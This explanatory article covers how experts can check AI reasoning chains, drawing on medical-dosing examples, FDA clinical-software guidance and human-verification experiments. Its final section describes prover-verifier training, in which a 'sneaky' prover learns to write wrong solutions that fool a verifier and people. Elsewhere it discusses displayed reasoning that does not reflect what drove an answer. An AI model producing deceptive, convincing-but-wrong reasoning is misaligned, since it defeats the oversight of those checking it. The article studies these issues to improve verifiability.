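# Making AI reasoning checkable by experts, and what consistent reasoning chains contribute

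## What it means for a professional to check an AI's reasoning

A language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time, based on the text so far and on patterns learned from a large body of training text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Current models usually write intermediate steps before answering a hard question, and researchers call this text a chain of thought, or reasoning chain. The steps matter to the reader, and they also affect the model's output because they become part of the input for the text that follows. For example, a number written in the second line is available when the model writes the fifth.

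Some products show users the model's raw chain of reasoning, and others show a summary of it, often written by a second model. Sometimes users see only an explanation that the model writes afterwards, on request. All three count as displayed reasoning, and they look much the same on a screen.

Doctors, lawyers and scientists now receive advice from AI, and for the most part they answer for what they do with it. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, said that physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any harm. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) points out that the same policy acknowledges physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system arrived at its recommendation. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya,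 2026) reported that provider groups were lobbying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, to make the tools' makers responsible, since the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Until that happens, professionals have to check the AI's advice themselves.

### A dose that depends on the kidneys

Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a patient whose kidneys work poorly needs less of them. One common estimate of kidney function is the Cockcroft-Gault formula. It uses the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how much blood plasma the kidneys clear of it each minute:

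clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), times 0.85 for women

Suppose a woman is 80, weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates her creatinine clearance by dividing (140 − 80) × 60 = 3,600 by 72 × 1.5 = 108, which gives 33. Multiplying by 0.85, the factor for women, gives 28 mL/min. If an imaginary drug's label specifies a reduced dose below 30, she should get the reduced dose.

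Now suppose that a model recommends the standard dose. A pharmacist who sees only that recommendation has no reason to suspect a mistake, because the standard dose is an ordinary order and nothing in the answer points to kidney function. To find the mistake, the pharmacist would have to do the whole calculation from the patient's record. If the model also shows its reasoning chain, the pharmacist can see the three patient values, the fraction, the result of 33, and the comparison with 30. The pharmacist can then notice that the factor for women is missing and correct the result with one multiplication. The chain also shows which creatinine result the model used, and so whether it was from this morning or last month.

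The mistake would be hard to find from results alone. This woman's figure is 50 divided by her creatinine without the factor and 42.5 divided by her creatinine with it. The two fall on different sides of 30 only when her creatinine is between about 1.42 and 1.67. At 1.2 both versions lead to the standard dose and at 2.0 both lead to the reduced one, so a hospital that audited only the final doses would score the faulty chain as right in both cases.

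### Correct, valid, faithful, consistent, checkable

A correct answer, then, is weak evidence about the reasoning above it. An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. If the chain opens with the formula without the 0.85 factor, as though that version applied to everyone, and every later line follows, the argument is valid but the dose is wrong because a premise is false. If the chain opens with the full formula and drops the factor during the arithmetic, the premises are true but the argument is invalid. A careful outsider can find the arithmetic error by comparing one line with another, but only someone who knows the formula, or looks it up, will notice that the formula itself is wrong.

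Displayed reasoning is faithful when it correctly reports what determined the answer. Perhaps most orders for this drug in the training text were for the standard dose, and the model gave that dose because of the pattern, without using the calculation it displayed. The pharmacist can't tell from the page whether this happened. Ashoo warns that because the model also generates the explanation, a physician may be evaluating a plausible story rather than an auditable record. Faithfulness is also independent of quality, since a model can display a flawless calculation that it didn't use or accurately report one that is full of errors.

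Consistency has two senses that are easy to confuse. A single chain is internally coherent when its steps and its answer do not contradict each other. Several chains for the same question can also agree with one another, and a technique called self-consistency takes the answer that most of them reach. The chain with the false formula may be consistent in both senses, because nothing in it contradicts anything else, and if the model omits the factor every time, twenty chains will agree on 33.

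An answer is checkable when the material that comes with it lets a competent person tell, with a reasonable amount of time and effort, whether it is right. A wrong answer can be checkable (the pharmacist sees in seconds that the 33 is an error), and a correct answer without supporting material may not be. Unlike validity and faithfulness, checkability also depends on who is reading and how long they have, so the four lines that a pharmacist can check are almost useless to the patient.

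### Three things to check

Ashoo divides the physician's work into three steps, and they fit other professions with small changes. They get more expensive as they go.

To check sources, a professional checks whether the references exist and contain what the model attributes to them. For the dose, this means looking for the threshold of 30 in the label and the 1.5 in the record. Ashoo calls this step straightforward, and a model can make it easier by quoting the relevant passage.

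To check a model's interpretation, the physician needs the knowledge to see whether it overstated a finding, missed an exclusion criterion, or applied a study to the wrong population. In the kidney example, suppose the label's 30 refers to Cockcroft-Gault clearance. Laboratories commonly print a different estimate of kidney function beside the creatinine result, and the equation now standard for that estimate gives this woman about 35. If the model compared the laboratory's 35 with the label's 30, its reasoning chain would quote two real documents accurately but reach the wrong dose.

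The last step is to ask whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence together and suits this patient. Cockcroft-Gault assumes a steady creatinine. If hers was 1.0 yesterday and is climbing, her kidney function is worse than the calculated 28, even though the calculation is correct. Ashoo's comment on this step is "who has the time". The recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is legitimate and every sentence defensible, because the error is in how the evidence is combined.

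A lawyer checking a draft brief confirms that the cited case exists, that the court held what the brief attributes to it, and that the holding applies to the client's facts.

Ashoo points out that if a physician must read the studies, weigh them and form a conclusion to know whether the AI's conclusion is right, the AI saves little of the original work, so it is unclear why the physician would use it at all.

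### Why the cost of checking matters

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) examines decisions in which an AI makes a recommendation and a person decides. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help the pair do better than either the person or the AI alone, which they call complementary performance, only to the extent that they let the person verify the recommendation. Showing how the AI reached its answer is mostly irrelevant for this purpose.

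Their main illustration is a maze. The AI must say whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", the person must either trust it blindly or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the path, the person can trace it, accept the answer if the path crosses no walls, and spend effort only on the mazes where it does. Computer scientists know this pattern from problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

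Suppose a person always checks the AI's answer first, solves the problem from scratch when the answer fails the check, and never misjudges a check. If the AI is right a fraction *p* of the time, checking saves time only when it takes less than *p* times as long as solving the problem. For a ten-minute problem, the check must take under nine minutes if the AI is right nine times in ten, and under one minute if it is right one time in ten.

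Even an AI that is usually wrong can improve a person's accuracy. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the other images alone, so together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. That figure doesn't account for the time the person spends examining the AI's wrong answers, which are nine out of every ten.

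Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation did not enable verification in 24 of them. Of those 24, 21 showed no complementary performance. In the other three, it was unclear whether the explanations helped, since people did as well with just the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. The five results where verification was possible all showed a gain. They came from mazes, trivia questions, questions answerable from Wikipedia, and two multiple-choice tasks in which people could interact with the AI.

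This is suggestive, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the outcomes were published, and it is easy to decide in hindsight that an explanation which helped must have made the answer verifiable. Most of the 29 tested highlighted words or lists of influential factors, which are very different from a chain of thought. Of the seven that used written rationales, four showed a gain and three showed no clear gain, so putting reasoning into sentences does not seem to determine whether an explanation helps.

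Verification comes in degrees, and sometimes an explanation can confirm an answer but not refute it. If a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but the maze may still have an exit. Likewise, a bad argument may accompany a correct answer, and Fok and Weld warn that a reader who spots the flaw may reject a correct recommendation. The dose is an easy case because correcting the reasoning chain immediately gives the right answer. Much professional work is harder to check. No explanation can verify a forecast that a particular person will reoffend, since the outcome depends partly on things that neither a human nor the AI can observe.

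How hard it is to check an AI's reasoning also depends on what the reader already knows. Fok and Weld draw on research on human groups, which lists the conditions under which one member can demonstrate a solution to the others. The group needs a shared system of concepts and enough information to solve the problem. The members who couldn't solve it themselves need enough knowledge to recognize a right answer, and the member who solved it needs the ability, motivation and time to show them. These conditions all hold when a pharmacist checks a written dose calculation, but they may not when a family doctor reads a summary of forty oncology trials.

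Fok and Weld's most disputable claim is that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single isolated decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can still be sound. If the clearance calculation is right, it supports the reduced dose whatever led the model to write it. This seems correct when the reader can check all of the reasoning. When the reader can verify only part of it and must trust the rest, the displayed steps serve as evidence about how the system works, so it matters whether they reflect how it reached its answer. Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

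Bowers and Ludäscher's *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* turns the same idea into a design principle: an AI system should accompany each answer with evidence that an expert or an outside tool can assess without trusting the model. Checking that evidence should be much easier than producing it. In philosophers' terms, the evidence belongs to the context of justification, while how the model found the answer belongs to the context of discovery.

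Their dialogue with Claude shows that displayed reasoning does not guarantee that a reader can check the answer. Asked whether 131 is prime, the model listed divisions by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, which are enough because the square root of 131 is below 12. Anyone can redo them. For 474,397,531, the same method would mean trying every prime up to about 21,781, so the model wrote a short program and answered yes. It again displayed a "thought process", but the skeptic had to trust the model or its code. After further questions, the model produced a certificate containing the prime factors of 474,397,530 (2 × 3 × 5 × 251³) and another number, which together let the reader confirm the answer with elementary arithmetic on remainders.

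### A legal definition

US law has, in effect, a test for checkable software. Software for diagnosis or treatment is ordinarily a medical device subject to FDA oversight, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision software that meets four conditions. The software must not be intended to analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendations.

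Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it remains a device, and its maker may have to show the FDA that it works. For software that meets the conditions, the law in effect accepts the clinician's review in place of the regulator's. But the test is one of purpose, so a product can pass without anyone having measured how many errors clinicians catch. Congress also allowed the government to return exempt software to regulation if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. In deciding this, the government must consider, among other things, whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the software's recommendations.

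The current reading of the review condition, known as Criterion 4, is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that the agency issued on January 6 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29. The FDA recommends that developers

- state the software's purpose, its intended users and its intended patients;
- identify the inputs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have;
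- describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
- show, for the individual patient, the relevant information and what is missing or unexpected in it.

The agency wants the plain-language account even when the software is complex or proprietary, and it warns against giving clinicians too much information. It also considers it helpful to show clinicians how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline.

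This list mixes two kinds of information. Validation studies show how often the software is right for patients like the clinician's. To find a missing 0.85, the clinician would have to check the patient's inputs and the logic applied to them, because no summary of a clinical study could reveal it.

In the FDA's examples, a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease passes if, among other things, it identifies the guideline behind the list, shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria, and flags missing data. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, even though its maker discloses training on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The clinician cannot see which inputs the program used, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables drove the result. A program that ranks depression treatments fails because it does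 not supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

By the same reasoning, a tool that printed only "standard dose" for the woman of 80 would fail, while one that showed her age, sex, weight and creatinine, the full formula and the current label would have a good case for passing. A single laboratory result in the record counts as medical information, not a signal. Since 2026, the FDA has not intended to enforce device rules against software merely for offering one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

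The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail Criterion 4 because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system, which grows when people have to act quickly. For example, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin can be exempt, but software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote for high-risk patients is a device, partly because that decision cannot wait.

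In the 2022 version of the guidance, this time limit was part of the condition about supporting recommendations, and critics objected that the statute contained no such limit. The law firm Covington notes that the 2026 version moves it to Criterion 4 without changing the practical result. The limit fits better there, because professionals can't usefully review a basis they have no time to read. But the FDA still has not defined "time critical". Covington also observes that the guidance does not address how generative AI products, such as medical chatbots for clinicians, could meet the conditions, so it remains unclear whether a displayed chain of thought would count as a "basis".

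The FDA has since begun to ask about such products in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), a discussion paper that is explicitly not guidance and changes no policy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, lists dosing by kidney function among the proposed tests. Functions for patients may also rank as riskier than those for clinicians, because patients cannot check the output.

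The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and override the system. This requirement does not apply yet because an amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, delayed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or education, from December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the advisory firm EY gives the date as August 2, 2028.

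## Whether written reasoning helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones

The FDA's review condition assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Several research groups have tested a simpler version of this assumption by showing people AI answers with or without the reasoning and counting the errors they caught. The people tested were students and paid online participants rather than practising professionals, and most of the questions came from school mathematics and science exams.

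### Measuring error verifiability

How often readers judge answers correctly is a misleading measure when the AI is usually right. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a reader who accepts every answer unread will be right 90% of the time and catch no errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that gives this reader no credit. It measures error verifiability, which is how much a justification helps a reader judge whether the answer is correct. The justification is whatever reasoning the user sees, so a hidden chain of thought doesn't count.

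The measure needs two judgments of each answer, one from the question and answer alone and one with the justification added. The first judgment sorts the answers into four cells:

- wrong answers that the reader accepts without the justification;
- wrong answers that the reader rejects without it;
- right answers that the reader rejects without it;
- right answers that the reader accepts without it.

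For each cell, Zhu and colleagues compute the share of answers that the reader judges correctly when given the justification. The score is the average of the four shares, so each cell counts equally, however many answers it holds.

A reader who accepts every answer scores 0 in both wrong-answer cells and 1 in both right-answer cells, for an average of 0.5 whether the model is right 50% or 90% of the time. A reader who ignores the justification and repeats the first judgment scores 1 in the two cells where that judgment was right and 0 in the other two, again averaging 0.5. A score of 1 means that the reader judges every answer correctly after seeing the justification.

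The standard dose is wrong for the 80-year-old woman but looks ordinary on its own, so it belongs in the first cell. If the reasoning chain shows the fraction without the 0.85 and the pharmacist notices the omission, that cell's share goes up. The reader is already right in the second and fourth cells, so a justification can only do harm there.

### How far AI raters can stand in for people

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so Zhu and colleagues had three small commercial models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of the judging. They also recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics and English test, to see how closely the models' judgments resembled people's. The students judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems, eight with the justification and eight without. They had at most four minutes for each answer and could not use paper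 or a calculator.

The students judged the answers correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. Each condition had at most 152 judgments, so the gap is about four judgments and could easily be chance. Still, the justification did not visibly help the students, who could mostly judge the answers without it.

The same justifications that did not help the students did help the AI raters when they had to reply at once. The raters were right only 55.0% of the time when they saw the answer alone, which is close to guessing, and 84.8% of the time when they also saw the justification.

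Zhu and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare the AI raters' individual judgments with the students'. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. When the AI raters saw only the answer, their kappa with the students was 0.065 if they replied immediately and 0.481 if they could first write a short piece of reasoning. When they also saw the justification and replied immediately, their kappa was 0.501. The main experiments therefore use raters that reason first when judging the answer alone and raters that reply immediately when judging it with the justification.

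Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement as high, though statisticians usually call a kappa near 0.5 moderate. It is good enough for comparing averages over many answers, but of little use for predicting which errors a particular person would catch. They also checked it only on mathematics. Because the raters behind the two judgments worked in different ways, the score reflects that difference as well as the justification.

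### Better models, and errors that are harder to see

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The base model has learned only to continue text. It then learns from example answers, and after that from preference training, which uses pairs of answers to push the model towards the kind that people or other models prefer. These are the results for Tulu on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

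| Stage | Model's accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong, accepted at first | Wrong, rejected at first | Right, rejected at first | Right, accepted at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 |
| After example answers | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Final release | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 |

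Zhu and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that training greatly improves accuracy while verifiability stagnates. For both models, the balanced score was higher at the end of training than at the start on all four tracked benchmarks, and preference training lowered it only on GSM8K.

But the improvement came mostly from right answers. In all eight comparisons between a base model and its final release, the raters became better at confirming right answers but worse at holding on to a correct rejection. Of the errors they would have missed from the answer alone, they caught more in some comparisons and fewer in others. The steepest fall was Tulu's on GSM8K, where the raters caught 72% of these errors before preference training and 60% after. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every justification more fluent, including those for wrong answers,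 and so removes clues that something is wrong. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

They then compared seven models of different sizes, and the more accurate ones tended to score lower. On GSM8K, OLMo 2 answered 75.4% of questions correctly and scored 0.760, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9% correctly and scored 0.569. These figures are uncertain because each benchmark had 200 questions and DeepSeek-V3 got only about eight of them wrong.

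MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, gives better evidence because the strong models made more mistakes on it. DeepSeek-V3 missed about 33 questions and Grok-4 about 57. Of the wrong answers that raters would have accepted without a justification, they rejected 5% from DeepSeek-V3 and 7% from Grok-4 after reading one, compared with 48% from OLMo 2. Of those they would have rejected without a justification, they still rejected only 28% from DeepSeek-V3 and 20% from Grok-4, compared with 84% from OLMo 2. The stronger models' justifications seem to have removed well-founded doubts.

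Part of this may be because a strong model's remaining mistakes are on hard questions, where any reader struggles, and sorting answers into four cells only roughly controls for difficulty. Llama 4 Maverick is also a clear exception. It was right on 90.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems and had the highest score of the seven models there, 0.833, so accuracy and verifiability can go together. All seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

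Rewording the justifications did not help much. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite them as numbered steps, in a formal style, or in fewer words. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered the score for all three models tested, by as much as 0.080, and elsewhere the effects were small and mixed. The researchers also tried adding doubt to the answers with the lowest confidence. This worked about as well as adding doubt to every answer, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

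New information did help. In mathematics, it came from disagreements between several of the model's own attempts. For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and the rewritten text included a visible note wherever that model found an error or could not verify a claim. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. In the kidney calculation, numbering the steps of a chain that omits the 0.85 does not supply the missing factor, but a note that the formula has another factor for women gives the pharmacist information the chain lacked. How reliable these notes are depends on the model that checks the claims.

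### Which layout helps people find errors

Layout may not affect AI raters the way it affects people. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people recruited from university classes the same problems in six formats, all generated by GPT-5. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and questions that require combining facts from several passages. The researchers kept only problems the model had answered correctly in all six formats. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the reasoning and asked participants to find the step containing it.

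| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Located the planted error | False alarms on sound reasoning | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 |
| Majority chain with its agreement score | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.61 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 |
| Subproblems solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 |
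| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.08 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain step-by-step text was the best on both measures. Participants also rated it the easiest to understand and the one they would rely on most.

Each format received at most 50 judgments in the error task, on sound and flawed reasoning together. The detection rates of 95.5% and 57.1% are consistent with finding 21 of 22 errors and 12 of 21, a large difference even with so few judgments. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% are consistent with two and five mistakes on 26 sound pieces of reasoning, a difference that could well be luck. Only the subproblem and template formats had planted errors in the fact-combining questions, so their mix of tasks differed from that of the other formats.

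The subproblem format is a partial exception to Lim and colleagues' point that people preferred formats that served them badly. Participants most often chose it as the best format for critical evaluation and for locating errors, and they did locate 90.5% of the errors in it. But they also saw errors that weren't there more often than in any other format, so they may simply have read it more suspiciously.

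Another experiment found that added structure can help. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 participants grade-school mathematics solutions in one of four forms. The error-detection rate was 73.5% with ordinary text, 80.6% with text that readers could step through using buttons and colour-coded values, 82.5% with reasoning laid out like a short program, and 85.6% with a diagram that had arrows from each quantity to the next. The diagram was also the quickest to check, at 57.9 seconds per problem against 64.7 for ordinary text.

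The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lim and colleagues prompted the model separately for each format, so the formats differ in wording, length and detail as well as structure. Zhou and colleagues changed only how the reasoning was displayed, letting readers move through it at their own pace and see where each number came from. However, nine in ten of the solutions in their pool contained a planted error, so readers who distrusted every solution would usually have been right. A pharmacist who did the same with doses that are nearly always right would usually be wrong. For the kidney calculation, the useful part of a display like Zhou and colleagues' is probably the link from the 1.5 in the fraction back to the laboratory result.

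### Readers who cannot solve the problem

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati deliberately chose readers who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

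There were five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's raw chain of thought, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation of why it might be right and why it might be wrong. Different models wrote the summaries and both kinds of explanation after R1 had answered.

Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy and its recall, the share of right answers that participants accepted. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers that participants rejected. The two-sided group had 60.4% accuracy and 67.7% recall, so it rejected 53.1% of the wrong answers (2 × 60.4 − 67.7).

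| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected (derived) | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Raw chain of thought | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the chain | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

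False trust, in the last column, is the share of the answers participants judged correct that were wrong. In Palod and colleagues' results, it was highest in the group that saw no explanation. This contradicts their introduction, which claims that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust. They attribute the result to that group's limited knowledge of the subject, but they chose all five groups for their limited knowledge.

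The abstract also claims that traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. This roughly fits the one-sided argument, which Palod and colleagues report raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. The raw chain left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, at 54.0%, but raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points. The chain was therefore somewhat informative, and its readers were exactly as accurate overall as those who saw both sides.

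The two-sided explanation's gain came from wrong answers, which professionals usually care most about. It was the only format with which participants rejected more than half of them. But that rate was about six points higher than with the answer alone, and each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could produce a difference of that size.

The arguments against an answer were not necessarily evidence against it. In one example, the model solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that the solution contained any of them. Such a list is more like a guide to what to check. That could be enough for the pharmacist, since "the calculation may omit the factor for women" points to the missing 0.85.

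Whether an explanation helps may also depend on how much the reader knows. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, judgments were 80.0% accurate with the answer alone and 61.5% with the two-sided explanation. Among those who thought they might solve the problem given time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with the two-sided explanation. These subgroups are small, but the pattern would make sense, since objections help a reader who is unsure and distract one who already knows the answer.

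Participants also rated whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, but these ratings were a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which another model had written after the fact, and for only 56.5% of the raw chains. When they found a raw chain helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they did not find it helpful.

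### Missing steps and a confident tone

The kind of error matters too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online participants one reasoning chain each and asked whether it contained an error. Each chain described an image and a short scenario and ended with a judgement that some behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. Some chains had no flaws. In the rest, the researchers had either removed a necessary step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail that was not in the image or the text.

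Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the clean chains, so some of the reports on chains with missing steps probably came from general suspicion rather than from noticing the gap. People who missed a flaw trusted the system almost as much as people who had read a clean chain, with average trust ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale.

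Contradictions and inventions appear in the text, where a reader can find them. To notice a missing step, such as the omitted 0.85, the reader must already know what should have been there. Missing steps also seem to be common. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56–68% of reasoning chains from six models that can read images, more often than either contradictions or inventions.

The same six models had similar trouble as checkers, catching between 30% and 68% of the missing steps. Detection depended heavily on the wording of the request. It was 31% with a general request to look for errors and 79% with one that described the possible kinds of error, while false alarms on clean chains stayed at 20%. When the request focused on missing steps, detection rose to 90% and false alarms to 50%. Park and colleagues did not test this on people, but the results suggest that a checklist of what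 a dose calculation must contain would help more than general advice to read carefully.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains by inserting words such as "definitely" or "might". Participants reported errors in 40.5% of confident chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of hedged ones, while their agreement and trust barely changed. These percentages combine clean and flawed chains, so the lower rate for confident chains could partly reflect fewer false alarms. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which is worrying if those are the flaws readers already find hardest to see.

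Moral judgments are an unusual test because people can reasonably disagree about both the verdict and which steps need to be stated. A reader may have thought a missing premise was too obvious to mention, whereas there is less room to disagree about a factor missing from a dosing formula.

### Training a model to write for a checker

In all of these experiments, researchers altered a model's existing reasoning or varied how they presented it. Another approach is to train the model to produce reasoning that is easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first shows why this might be necessary. The OpenAI researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became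 largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that are wrong and convince it anyway. One round goes as follows:

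1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions whose final answers they already know, so that it learns to score the right ones higher.
2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier. The helpful solutions become more convincing, and the deceptive ones begin to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.
3. They add the new solutions to the mixture, including the deceptive ones, and train a fresh verifier on it.

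In later rounds, the verifier also trains on the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers. The prover then needs subtler tricks to get wrong solutions accepted, and its helpful solutions have to pass a stricter check. No one labels the individual steps, so any gain in clarity comes from training the prover to write solutions that a weaker verifier accepts.

Kirchner and colleagues define the game's goal with two conditions. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution *z* to problem *x*.

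- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and *v*(*x*, *z*) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem and every prover of the same kind, however deceptive, *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0 whenever the solution is wrong.

They proved that, in an idealized game where the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then makes its best reply, a stable outcome exists exactly when both conditions can hold. The proof lets the prover be any function from problems to solutions and requires the prover's rewards to follow two rules. A solution that fits the prover's role must always earn more than one that does not, and among solutions that fit, a more convincing one must earn more. Real language models do not satisfy the proof's assumptions, and the reward that worked best in practice broke the rules by penalizing any solution less convincing than average. So the theorem describes the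 outcome training aims for but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

Both models in the experiment belonged to the GPT-4 family. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people given 45 seconds to judge the helpful solutions became faster and more accurate. By the end, the model's solutions were as easy to check as they had been before training, and far more of them were correct. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that people benefited at all, since only a small model had checked solutions during training.

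The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. Training worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

In the deceptive role, the model's mistakes became more isolated and harder to see, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, though this test was a pilot with design flaws. The same network plays both roles, so a model trained this way has practised writing wrong solutions that look right.

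Training for clarity also lowered accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. On their grade-school problems, the game produced a model with about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kim and Lee propose to avoid the tax by using two models. The solver learns only to get answers right. The translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check and must keep the same final answer. As in the original game, a deceptive version, here of the translator, learns to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.

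This also changes the definition of checkable. Kirchner and colleagues require the helpful prover to be right on every problem, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions and reject every wrong one. Kim and Lee's definition is closer to what a pharmacist needs from a tool that sometimes makes mistakes. In training, they rewarded the translator for convincing versions of right answers and penalized it for convincing versions of wrong ones.

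Dividing the work between a solver and a translator preserved accuracy. The solver was right on 57.0% of the test problems and the translator on 56.9%, while Kim and Lee's own version of the original game reached only 22.3%. They acknowledge that part of this gap may exist because the prover in their version could not reason before writing its solution. The models were small and old by 2026 standards, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check.

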